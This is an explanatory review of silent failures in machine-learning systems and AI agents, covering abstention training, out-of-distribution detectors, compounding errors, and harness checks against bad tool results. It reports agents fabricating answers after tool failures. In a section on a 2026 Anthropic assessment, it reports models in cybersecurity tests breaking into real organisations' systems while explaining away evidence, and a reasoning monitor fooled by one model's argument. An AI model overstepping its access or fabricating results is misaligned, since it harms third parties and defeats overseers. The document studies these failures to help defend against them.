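Removing the right answer made the eight models abstain only about 5 percentage points more often on average. The models differed far more in how often they abstained overall. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the right answer is among the options, which seems too harsh, since abstaining is reasonable when a model can't identify the right answer.

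The first two columns also show how much the ranking depends on the scoring. By ordinary accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash comes first among these four and Astra last. If each wrong answer loses a point, Astra comes first with 31 points per hundred questions and Terra last with 4. One reason for caution is that other models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

### Rewarding a model for abstaining

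If scoring causes guessing, a different reward in training should reduce it. The obvious scheme gives 1 point for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate reward, c, for abstaining. A model that succeeds with probability p should abstain whenever p is less than c. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this scheme often fails. In a maze where a small network could either reach the goal or retreat to a safe square, it almost never retreated when c was 0.1 and always retreated when c was 0.3 or more.

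The reason is that a model learns from the differences between its attempts. Early in training it succeeds rarely, so retreating pays better and becomes more common. Once nearly every attempt ends in a retreat, there are almost no successes left to learn from, and the model is stuck. Arora and colleagues therefore maximise

(1 − c) · log(probability of success) + c · log(1 − probability of error)

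The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. As success becomes rarer, training pushes more strongly to restore it.

They trained a small language model this way on mathematics problems, with a sentence in each prompt that set the degree of caution. On problems from the AIME, a difficult school competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Most of the wrong answers had therefore been avoidable guesses. Though it had trained only on mathematics, the model also scored 0.677 on AbstentionBench, against 0.590 for a standard model of similar size. (This score combines how many of the right occasions a model abstains on with how many of its abstentions are right.)

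In the game Minesweeper, where a wrong move ends the game, another model trained with a reward for stopping safely won more often (77.4% of games against 67.4%) and hit fewer mines. These results support Kalai's explanation, but Arora and colleagues used small models and didn't test programming or other long tasks, where a safe way to stop is harder to define.

### Detectors as an added exception flag

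The alternative to retraining a model is to add a detector, which serves as the missing exception flag by raising an alarm when an input's score crosses a threshold.

The simplest detector flags an input when the model's confidence, the largest pₖ, is low. Another uses log(exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …), often called an energy score, which depends on the size of the class scores as well as the margin between them. Suppose one input gets class scores of 10 and 9, and another gets 1 and 0. The confidence is 0.73 for both, but the energy score is 10.3 for the first and 1.3 for the second. An energy detector can therefore flag only the second input, while a confidence detector must flag both or neither.

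Distance scores look inside the network instead. Let z be the list of numbers, or *features*, that an inner layer computes from the input. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the average μ of a class in the training data,

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where Σ records how much the features normally vary, separately and together. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class. Suppose the features vary independently, and an input is 5 units from the average on each of two of them. If the first normally varies by about 1 unit, it adds 25 to D². If the second varies by about 10 units, it adds only 0.25, because a departure of 5 is nothing unusual there.

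Both kinds of score miss differences that the network hasn't learned to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out that a network learns features that separate the classes it was trained on, and these may not separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A network that tells cats from dogs by their ears may have no feature that responds to wheels. Only a few features help detect any particular kind of unfamiliar input, and engineers usually can't tell which ones without examples of it.

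Researchers often grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a fairly high AUROC can still accept most unfamiliar inputs. Using the confidence of Hein's animal-and-vehicle network to tell its own test images from house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.85, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

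It is easier to detect that a whole batch of data has changed. A *two-sample test* compares a batch of new inputs with a batch of old ones and asks whether chance could explain the difference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over t of |F_old(t) − F_new(t)|

Here F(t) is the share of inputs with a score of at most t. Suppose 20% of last month's images had a confidence of 0.8 or less, and 45% of today's do. The largest gap between the two distributions is then at least 0.25. With 200 images in each batch, a gap above about 0.14 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm. With 20 images in each, the threshold is about 0.43, so a gap of 0.25 would not raise an alarm.

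In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) argued that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently where well-designed software would give a warning, so they compared ways to detect changes in the data a model receives. Across the changes they tried, the best method ran each input through an already trained classifier and used two-sample tests to compare the results for old and new data. They also trained models to tell old data from new, which helped show what had changed and whether the change was harmful.

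A test can also raise an alarm over a harmless change. Kang and colleagues used a similar old-or-new classifier to measure how unfamiliar a dataset was, and noted that it would give a high score to a batch containing only one familiar kind of image. If a clinic that used to send all sorts of X-rays starts sending only children's, the classifier can easily tell the new batch from the old data, but the model may handle every image well.

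### Silent failures in medical images

*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) defines a silent failure as a wrong prediction with a high confidence score. The paper compares nine ways to compute that score on four kinds of medical image. The tests used ordinary images, deliberately corrupted images, images from other clinics or laboratory batches, and images of kinds of disease absent from the training data.

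Their measure removes the least confident predictions one at a time and averages the error rate of those that remain. Take four predictions, one of them wrong. If the wrong one has the lowest confidence, the error rates are 1/4, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is about 6%. If it has the highest, they are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, and the average is 52%. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second nobody could use its confidence to find the mistake. These are the results for the plain softmax confidence:

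| Images | Ordinary | Corrupted | Other clinic or batch | Unfamiliar disease type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 49.3% |
| Cells under a microscope | 13.3% | 55.6% | 32.4% | – |
| Lung nodules | 6.7% | 8.2% | – | 12.1% |

The skin-lesion row is the most worrying. Tests on ordinary images, corrupted images and another clinic's images would have shown almost no silent failures, but confidence was nearly useless on a lesion type those tests didn't include. The best of the nine scores reached only 45.5% there. In other cases, malignant lesions from a new clinic were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data. They looked like the benign ones, so the classifier labeled them benign with high confidence.

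None of the more elaborate scores reliably beat plain softmax confidence. The best score overall came from averaging several predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, but its advantage was small. One method did better than all the others on images from a New York hospital but fell behind on images from Barcelona. Bungert and colleagues concluded that none of these systems was reliable enough for high-stakes medical use.

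### What newer benchmarks found

More recent work hasn't produced a detector that is best everywhere. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently. On average, detection improved with the network's accuracy up to a point and then got worse. The best detector also depended on the training method, so a team that retrains its model for better accuracy may make its detector less effective without changing the detector itself.

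According to *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), rankings of detectors don't carry over from one set of images to another either. The Mahalanobis distance works well when each class forms a compact cluster of features, but it does worse on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. NegLabel, a detector that compares images with a large vocabulary of words for things outside the known classes, does well when that vocabulary covers the unfamiliar inputs but fails on some sets of small images.

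Two medical papers disagree about how well distance-based detectors work. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that subtle differences in how a machine records an image can make a classifier worse without triggering these detectors. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports more promising results for flagging unfamiliar recordings of brain activity. Its diagnostic model did little better than chance on these recordings, and softmax confidence barely separated them from familiar ones, but a detector that models the training data separated them much better. The papers may disagree because small changes in a scanner are harder to detect than recordings unlike any in the training data.

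A detector may notice a change in its inputs without showing whether it is a harmless change of lighting or a deliberate attack. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that several detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, yet gave very similar scores to quite different kinds of unfamiliar image. Such detectors give the same warning for every kind of change, whereas IEEE 754 floating-point arithmetic has five exception flags, so a program can ignore rounding and react to 0/0.

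Another approach is to estimate how much accuracy a model has lost on new, unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods for this on 29 datasets and 1,444 models. The methods worked on some kinds of change, such as artificial blur and noise, but not on all the changes found in real data.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Many of these benchmarks reward a detector for finding unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should instead catch wrong predictions, and that a model can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. They illustrate this with a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. As they increasingly brightened the photographs, its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%.

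At the strongest setting, one photograph of a cat is badly washed out, but the network still classifies it correctly, so a detector that flagged it as unfamiliar would discard a correct answer. The network also misclassifies an unaltered photograph of a frog from the ordinary test set. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss that mistake and the others among the 6.3% of ordinary images that the network gets wrong. A detector that treated the mildest brightening as unfamiliar would reject 804 right answers and 196 wrong ones for every thousand images brightened that way.

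Wrong predictions are also easier to define than unfamiliar inputs, since anyone with labelled images can check for them. Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on 27 collections of unfamiliar images. They report that a good score for detecting unfamiliar images can make a system look safer than it is, and that the monitor with the best score isn't necessarily the one that catches the most errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts their definition and adds that even the training data usually contains images that the network misclassifies.

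The objection helps explain why plain softmax confidence was competitive in Bungert's study but did badly on recordings of brain activity. Bungert and colleagues graded it on finding wrong predictions, including wrong predictions about familiar images, which the model often makes with low confidence. The researchers who used brain recordings graded it on finding unfamiliar inputs. They argue that people should not trust a model's predictions on such inputs because its training data included nothing comparable.

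That argument has some force, because a network's measured accuracy of 93.7% is evidence about photographs like those in the test set. An alarm about unfamiliar inputs warns users that the figure may no longer apply, even before anybody has labelled the new data so that errors can be counted. The two definitions agree on a picture of something outside the network's classes, such as the bicycle among the animals, because every answer is wrong. But Guérin and colleagues are right that, once labels exist, a monitor meant to prevent errors should be judged by the errors it prevents. *TASTE* (2026) tries to combine the two aims in a detector that takes the model's task into account, and tests it on both harmless and harmful changes.

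### How many alarms are real

Unfamiliar inputs are often rare, and this makes even a good detector's alarms unreliable. Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them while raising a false alarm on 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs:

- 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 9,900 are familiar, and the detector flags 495 of them.

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are real. In general, if a share π of inputs is unfamiliar, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is a, the share of real alarms is

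πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

This problem doesn't show up in the AUROC, which doesn't depend on π. It is also hard to see in a test set with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, where 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real. The assumed rates are optimistic as well. In Hein's experiment, the confidence detector caught only 22% of the house numbers at the same 5% false-alarm rate. If 1% of inputs were unfamiliar, just 4% of its alarms would be real.

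Lowering the false-alarm rate raises the share of alarms that are real far more than catching the last few unfamiliar inputs does. If the detector caught all 100 unfamiliar inputs, that share would rise only from 16% to 17%. If it raised false alarms on 0.5% of familiar inputs instead of 5%, the share would be 66%. How strict to make the threshold still depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

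A second detector could also check every alarm. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 78% of the alarms it confirmed would be real, but the pair would miss about 10 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs instead of 5. Two detectors that use the same network's features probably make many of the same mistakes, which would make the gain smaller.

A detector's overall alarm rate can be informative even when most of its individual alarms are false. In the example, the detector flags 5.9% of all inputs. If the share of unfamiliar inputs rose from 1% to 20%, it would flag 23%, and a team tracking this rate would notice the change even if people had stopped reading individual alarms.

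## How errors spread when an AI system continues

A classifier that mislabels one photograph can still label the next correctly. But many AI systems now work through long tasks in which each step starts from the results of earlier ones. If such a system makes a mistake and continues, the mistake becomes part of the input to later steps.

### The chance of finishing without an error

Suppose a task has n steps, and the system gets each one right with probability p, whatever happened before it. The chance that it gets all of them right is pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, this is about 37%.

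In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that a task can be ln s / ln p steps long before the chance of an error-free run falls to a given level s.

| Chance that a step is right | Chance that 100 steps are all right | Steps until that chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

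Raising a system's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long feasible, though the gain looks small on a test with short questions.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of going wrong, and that nobody corrects a mistake once it has happened. Correction can make the real outcome much better. Suppose a check after each step catches 90% of errors and never raises a false alarm. The system can halt at the first error the check catches, or it can repeat the step until the check passes. With 100 steps and 99% accuracy, the results are:

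| Response to a caught error | Finishes, all steps right | Finishes with an unnoticed error | Halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 36.6% | 63.4% | – |
| Halt | 36.6% | 3.9% | 59.5% |
| Repeat the step | 90.4% | 9.6% | – |

Repeating gives far more correct results than halting, but also more than twice as many silent failures. Halting leads to fewer silent failures because a run with one missed error often has another that the check catches, and stopping there keeps the bad result from going out.

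The last row also holds only if the first failure doesn't make a second attempt more likely to fail. This is often true of a network timeout, but it was not true of the spare unit on Ariane 5.

### When one mistake leads to another

Errors can also make later errors more likely. Researchers first worked out the consequences for *imitation learning*, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert, for example learning to steer from recordings of a good driver. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states a bound that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. If the program can lose at most one point per step and chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε, then over H steps it loses at most roughly εH² points compared with the expert, and never more than H.

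The total error can grow with the square of the number of steps because the program may be unable to undo its mistakes. Recordings of a good driver, who stays in the middle of the lane, contain few examples of how to get back from the edge of the road. A program that drifts there is therefore more likely to make another mistake. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) describes how this leads to still less familiar situations and larger errors. In the worst case the program never recovers, so a mistake at step 1 of 100 spoils all 100 steps, a mistake at step 2 spoils 99, and so on. If the program has a small chance ε of making a mistake at each of H steps, the expected number of spoiled steps is about εH²/2.

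A program that has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each step, and never recovers from one, gets about 5 of 100 steps wrong on average. Over 200 steps it gets about 19 wrong, nearly four times as many. If its errors were independent, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the loss can grow even faster, exponentially with the number of steps, when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. This holds however long the expert's demonstrations are.

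In a 2011 method called DAgger, the program drives, the expert says what to do in the situations the program reaches, and the program trains on those answers as well. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), this replaces H² in the bound with μH, where μ is roughly the most points one mistake can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. If μ is 3, the bound for a 1% error rate over 100 steps is about 3 points instead of 100. But if the car can go over a cliff, μ can be as large as H, and the guarantee is no better than before.

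Many researchers have found that methods like DAgger beat plain copying in practice, though *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) cautions that the length of the task may not be the reason. The theory does show that correction helps most while mistakes are still reversible.

### Errors in a model's own context

A language model works from its *context*, which is the text it was given and the text it has already written. Its earlier mistakes therefore remain in its input. Sinha and colleagues tested whether these mistakes cause more mistakes, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge.

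In one experiment, models received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with 99% accuracy on every turn and independent errors would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

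The share of individual turns that were right also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as right if the model added the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake in the total does not by itself explain the fall.

To test whether the growing length of the context caused the drop in accuracy, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct record, very large models were almost perfect, so length was not much of a problem for them. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the record rose. The researchers call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

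Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns helped the models that don't reason, but telling them to check their own answers only partly fixed the problem.

Many newer models reason before they answer, so they may be less prone to this problem than the figures suggest. But the reasoning models in the experiment never referred back to their earlier answers, and a model can't ignore its earlier answers in a task that requires building on them.

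### Tool failures with and without an error message

An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a program that edits files. Ordinary code, called a *harness*, runs each call and puts the result into the model's context. If a tool fails, the agent may therefore continue from an error message or bad data.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied what a model does immediately after a tool fails. In one example, a user asks for a bank account balance, and the tool reports the status "ok" but returns "#Zx!!" instead of a number. An honest answer is that the service returned an unreadable value. Sethi and colleagues call an answer dishonest if it states a balance without a warning or refuses for a made-up reason, such as having no access to account balances.

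They required the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to call the tool and made sure that every result was unusable. With a typical prompt for a deployed assistant, 14.1% of the answers were dishonest. The rate depended mostly on whether the tool admitted that it had failed:

| What the tool returned | Status reported | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters | ok | 23.3% |
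| Outdated or expired data | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Data cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |

The top two rows probably overstate how often the model invented a number, because an answer that repeats "[REDACTED]" or "#Zx!!" as the balance also counts as dishonest. A person would notice such an answer, but a program that received it might not detect the problem. An answer that treats missing data as zero also counts as dishonest, and Kahan blamed this error for the trouble on the USS Yorktown.

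Sethi and colleagues then added an instruction to begin each answer with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. The line works much like an exception flag, since other software can read it without interpreting the rest of the answer. However, every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so the test couldn't show how often a model would write FAILED when the result was usable.

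In longer tasks, error messages help less. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents tasks with real files and databases and made one tool fail in each run. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. When the fault was denied permission, the agents usually reported that they couldn't get the data, but 15.3% of those runs still ended in a fabricated answer.

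Partial results were the worst fault, leading to fabrication in 38.3% of runs. One agent received half the rows of a sales file and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The remaining rows looked like a complete file, whereas cut-off data did little harm in Sethi's test because the requested value was visibly missing. In 91% of runs where a fault returned incomplete or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once.

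Kaynar and colleagues also tried correcting the agent while it worked. A second, stronger model monitored it for problems, and ordinary code compared its final answer with what the tools had returned. Fabrication across all faults fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. An earlier version of the check, which only asked a model whether the answer was made up, rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones. The improved check can still miss errors. If it recalculated total revenue from the rows the agent received, it would get the same wrong total of $32,000.

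*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measures separately whether agents notice a fault and whether they recover from it. Agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials with no added fault, partly because the test environments themselves produce some errors. Models that reason step by step noticed faults less often than similar models that don't, but changed course more often. Both kinds of model recovered about equally well.

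In Kraishan's study, a wrong value did not clearly reduce the share of tasks that ended in the right state, so an unnoticed error doesn't always spread. But Kraishan judged recovery by the final state of the files, bookings and accounts, so a wrong number that the agent only passed on to the user would not count as a failure.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects on recovery, using a benchmark called ToolMaze. The benchmark distinguishes explicit faults, such as a "not found" error, from implicit ones, in which the result has the right format but makes no sense, such as a negative number of items in stock. Some faults affect one call and others are permanent. To recover, an agent has to try again, use another tool or, if nothing else will work, give up.

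Across nine models, agents recovered from 81% of temporary explicit faults but only about 28% of temporary implicit ones. For permanent faults, the rates were 38% and about 18%. The gap between explicit and implicit faults averaged 37 percentage points, even though the models were told in the prompt that tools might fail. Among the models with published weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in completing fault-free tasks, but only about 5 points in recovery. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses the same benchmark to test a harness that rechecks suspicious results and then warns the model.

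### Errors that pass between agents

In a multi-agent system, several models divide the work. One may plan, another carry out the plan, and a third review the result. This gives errors more ways to spread, but also provides more chances to catch them.

In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test suite of 12 such systems and used three of them to compare designs. They classed about 75% of the failures as silent, meaning that the system finished normally but the answer was wrong or lacked necessary information. Exceptions and timeouts together made up about 8%. The silent share depends on what counts as silent, since nearly half of all failures were missing or incomplete answers, some of which a user might well notice. The study used small, cheap models, and other models classified the failures and often disagreed about the type.

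A correction step can itself cause a failure. In one case, an agent found the right answer, but the agent in charge of revising the plan kept rejecting it until the run timed out.

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave security tasks to seven agent frameworks that write and repair code. They confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs (about 17%), where a silent failure is code that passes the available functional tests but is still insecure. In one example, a program built a system command from text that a user had typed, which could let an attacker run commands. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The code passed because the tests used only harmless text.

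In nearly half of the failures, the code lacked a necessary protection. Bai and colleagues traced these omissions through the logs from one agent role to the next and found that the reviewing agents had not stopped them. This doesn't show how often reviewers fail in general, because the 170 cases would not include code that a reviewer had fixed.

Different frameworks also produced similar insecure solutions. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be partly because all seven used the same model, GPT-4o-mini. If so, a reviewer based on that model may well miss the same problems. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so the 17% figure is weak evidence about current ones.

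### How an error page became a news analysis

Experiments like these last minutes or hours, so they can't show how long a silent failure survives in daily use. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its user regular summaries. One of them began with a single malformed character:

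1. The character, in text collected from the web, interrupted a program while it was writing a request to a language model.
2. The receiving software rejected the incomplete request with an error message, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function printed this message to the channel that the program used for its results, so the message went into storage as if it were a finding.
4. Another model call, with instructions to look for connections between findings, received a collection of error messages. The model wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
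5. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

As on Ariane 5, software treated diagnostic output as data. But here the result was fluent text on a plausible subject, and it triggered no automatic check. The most important fix was a tiny change that sent diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

In another incident, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as though the assistant had written it. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions for changing a security setting on the computer. Only four of the 22 incidents involved this general kind of fabrication. The others had more ordinary causes, such as a job that nobody had scheduled or an error message that lost its useful details as it passed between programs.

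The failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of them, although the system had 4,286 automated tests. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the system's regular audit could not have fully caught any of them beforehand. For 13 of the 15, checks added afterwards would block at least half of the ways the incident could recur.

These figures come from one system with an unusually attentive owner. Wu included only failures that had been silent, so the figures leave out problems that the tests caught, as well as failures that nobody has found. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, built the system together and also classified the incidents, without independent coders. The 70% is therefore poor evidence about agents in general. The step-by-step histories are more useful, because they show how an error can pass through several programs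 that each work as designed.

### When a model explains away the evidence

The agents in the cases so far mostly lacked a clear sign that something was wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had many signs of a problem and continued.

The incidents happened during cybersecurity tests in which a model has to break into a target system and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

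In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote that their surroundings were simulated. It withdrew that account after a longer investigation. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which it calls *biased reasoning*, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

The evidence is strongest for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual tool results from the incident, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the model had been during the incident. In other experiments, Anthropic restarted the model partway through the incident and made it clearer that the system was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

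In the first experiment, as in Sinha's, earlier context made a model's later judgments worse. But the second experiment suggests that a mistaken belief was not the whole problem, since the model was willing to continue even when it thought the harm might be real. Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in the model's training.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. An internal research model stopped once it realised its surroundings were real, but in most repeated runs it continued. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort the task but found no way to.

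Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued other goals or tried to hide what they did. It has since added tests for this behaviour, tightened the security of its test environments and set requirements for outside partners. It has also given the research organisation METR access for an independent investigation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulated version of its incident, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

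Anthropic also checked whether its current monitors would have caught the original incidents. The monitors that can block an action as it happens did so reliably. Another kind, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

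## Whether warnings change what agents and people do

Agents invented far fewer answers when a tool reported its own failure than when it returned bad data without a warning. Adding the missing warning helps only if the agent or person who receives it acts differently, and agents often don't.

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi tested SilentGuard, a harness that checks the results of tool calls. They compared what happens when an agent continues with a bad result, when the harness adds a warning, and when the harness withholds the result. They used the same faults each time, so the comparison is unusually direct.

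### A filter that the server ignores

The faults occur in APIs, which programs use to request data from one another. Suppose an agent asks a catalogue how many of its tumour samples passed quality control, but the documentation gives a slightly wrong name for the quality filter. Some APIs reject the unknown name with an error. Others ignore the filter, count all the tumour samples and report success.

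Dip and colleagues sent slightly wrong filter names to 15 public research APIs, and 10 of them returned the unfiltered count without a warning. The worst was ChEMBL, a chemistry database, which returned 2,921,148 instead of the correct 4,225. Some APIs also ignored a filter with a mistyped value, or returned fewer records per page than requested without a warning. In all, 11 of the 15 failed silently in at least one way.

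A wrong count looks just like a right one, so the harness has to send the API more queries. For any two conditions A and B, the counts should satisfy

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose the catalogue contains 120 tumours, of which 90 passed quality control and 30 did not.

| Query | Working API | API that ignores the quality filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours that passed | 90 | 120 |
| Tumours that did not pass | 30 | 120 |
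| All tumours | 120 | 120 |

The numbers add up for the working API (90 + 30 = 120) but not for the faulty one (120 + 120 ≠ 120), so the harness can detect that something is wrong without having the right answer. It repeats the test for each condition in the question, so three conditions take six extra queries.

The identity assumes that every record either meets a condition or doesn't. If ten tumours had no quality result, a correct API might leave them out of both counts, just as a NaN is neither above nor below a limit. The check would then raise a false alarm.

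### Warning the agent or withholding the count

The main experiment used seven models with published weights and a catalogue of 400 invented records. Each question asked how many records met two or three conditions. The API returned only a count, so the agents couldn't inspect the records. Each fault affected every call, so asking again didn't help.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers with a fault | Range across models | Correct answers without a fault |
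|---|---|---|---|
| None (no check) | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warn, and allow "cannot be determined" as an answer | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withhold the count | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

The warning alone hardly helped. The agents noticed it but mostly gave the number anyway. Their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free tasks to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Exception flags, by contrast, often fail because nobody reads them.

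Adding a short line to the prompt that permitted the answer "cannot be determined" made a large difference. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models guess because scoring rewards guessing. But permission did not help without the check. When a prompt urged caution and allowed the agents to abstain but gave them no evidence of a fault, 73.3% of the answers were still wrong.

To withhold a count, SilentGuard removes it from the API's response and tells the agent to try a different query or say that the count cannot be determined. If the agent still reports a count that hasn't passed the check, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections, the harness itself answers "cannot be determined".

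SilentGuard therefore also gives the agent permission to abstain. Adding permission to a warning reduced the rate of wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%, and withholding reduced it further to 1.7%, so on average permission accounted for most of the reduction. Withholding mattered most for the models that ignored both the warning and the permission, one of which still gave wrong answers in 59% of its runs.

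Hiding the failed count from agents also seems to matter. In one variant, the harness accepted only counts that had passed the check but left the failed count visible. The share of wrong answers ranged from 0.5% to 24.8% across the seven models, partly because agents kept sending queries until a different one passed. A query that passes can still give the wrong answer, for example by correctly counting all tumours when the question was about only those that passed quality control.

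### A second model as judge

Many systems use a second model, or judge, to review the first one's work. Dip and colleagues tested such a judge with and without the results of the extra queries. In some runs its verdict was only advice to the agent, while in others the harness blocked any result the judge flagged. The table gives the share of wrong answers when there was a fault.

| Information given to the judge | Verdict is advice | Harness blocks flagged results |
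|---|---|---|
| No results from the extra queries | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Results from the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Without the extra queries, the judge received only a plausible number, so blocking on its verdict achieved almost nothing. It flagged 82.4% of faulty runs when the queries were included. But when the verdict was only advice, the agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

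The judge also flagged 13.9% of the fault-free runs. If only 1% of runs had a fault, about 6% of its flags would be correct, and an agent that ignored them would usually be right. A violation of the count identity is better evidence, because a working API with complete records always satisfies the identity.

### More capable models

Dip and colleagues later tested three models from OpenAI. The table again shows wrong answers when there was a fault.

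| Response to a failed check | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no check) | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warn the agent | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warn, and allow "cannot be determined" | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withhold the count | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

On average, withholding the count cut wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%. Sol was the most easily fooled without a check but responded well to a warning, while a warning did not improve Luna's results. Engineers who rely on warnings would therefore have to retest them whenever they change models, even between models from the same company.

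The warnings also appeared to make these models less accurate on fault-free tasks, where their accuracy fell from 92.1% with no check to 71.8% with warnings. SilentGuard's accuracy on those tasks was 98.1%. The drop is puzzling because the count identity should never have produced a warning on fault-free tasks. The logs might explain it, but the runs took place on an internal platform at the biotechnology company Genentech, whose policy prevents releasing the logs.

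When asked to run the check themselves, the three models gave wrong answers in only 4.5% of runs with a fault, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks was just 20.4%. Dip and colleagues suspect that the models mostly refused to answer.

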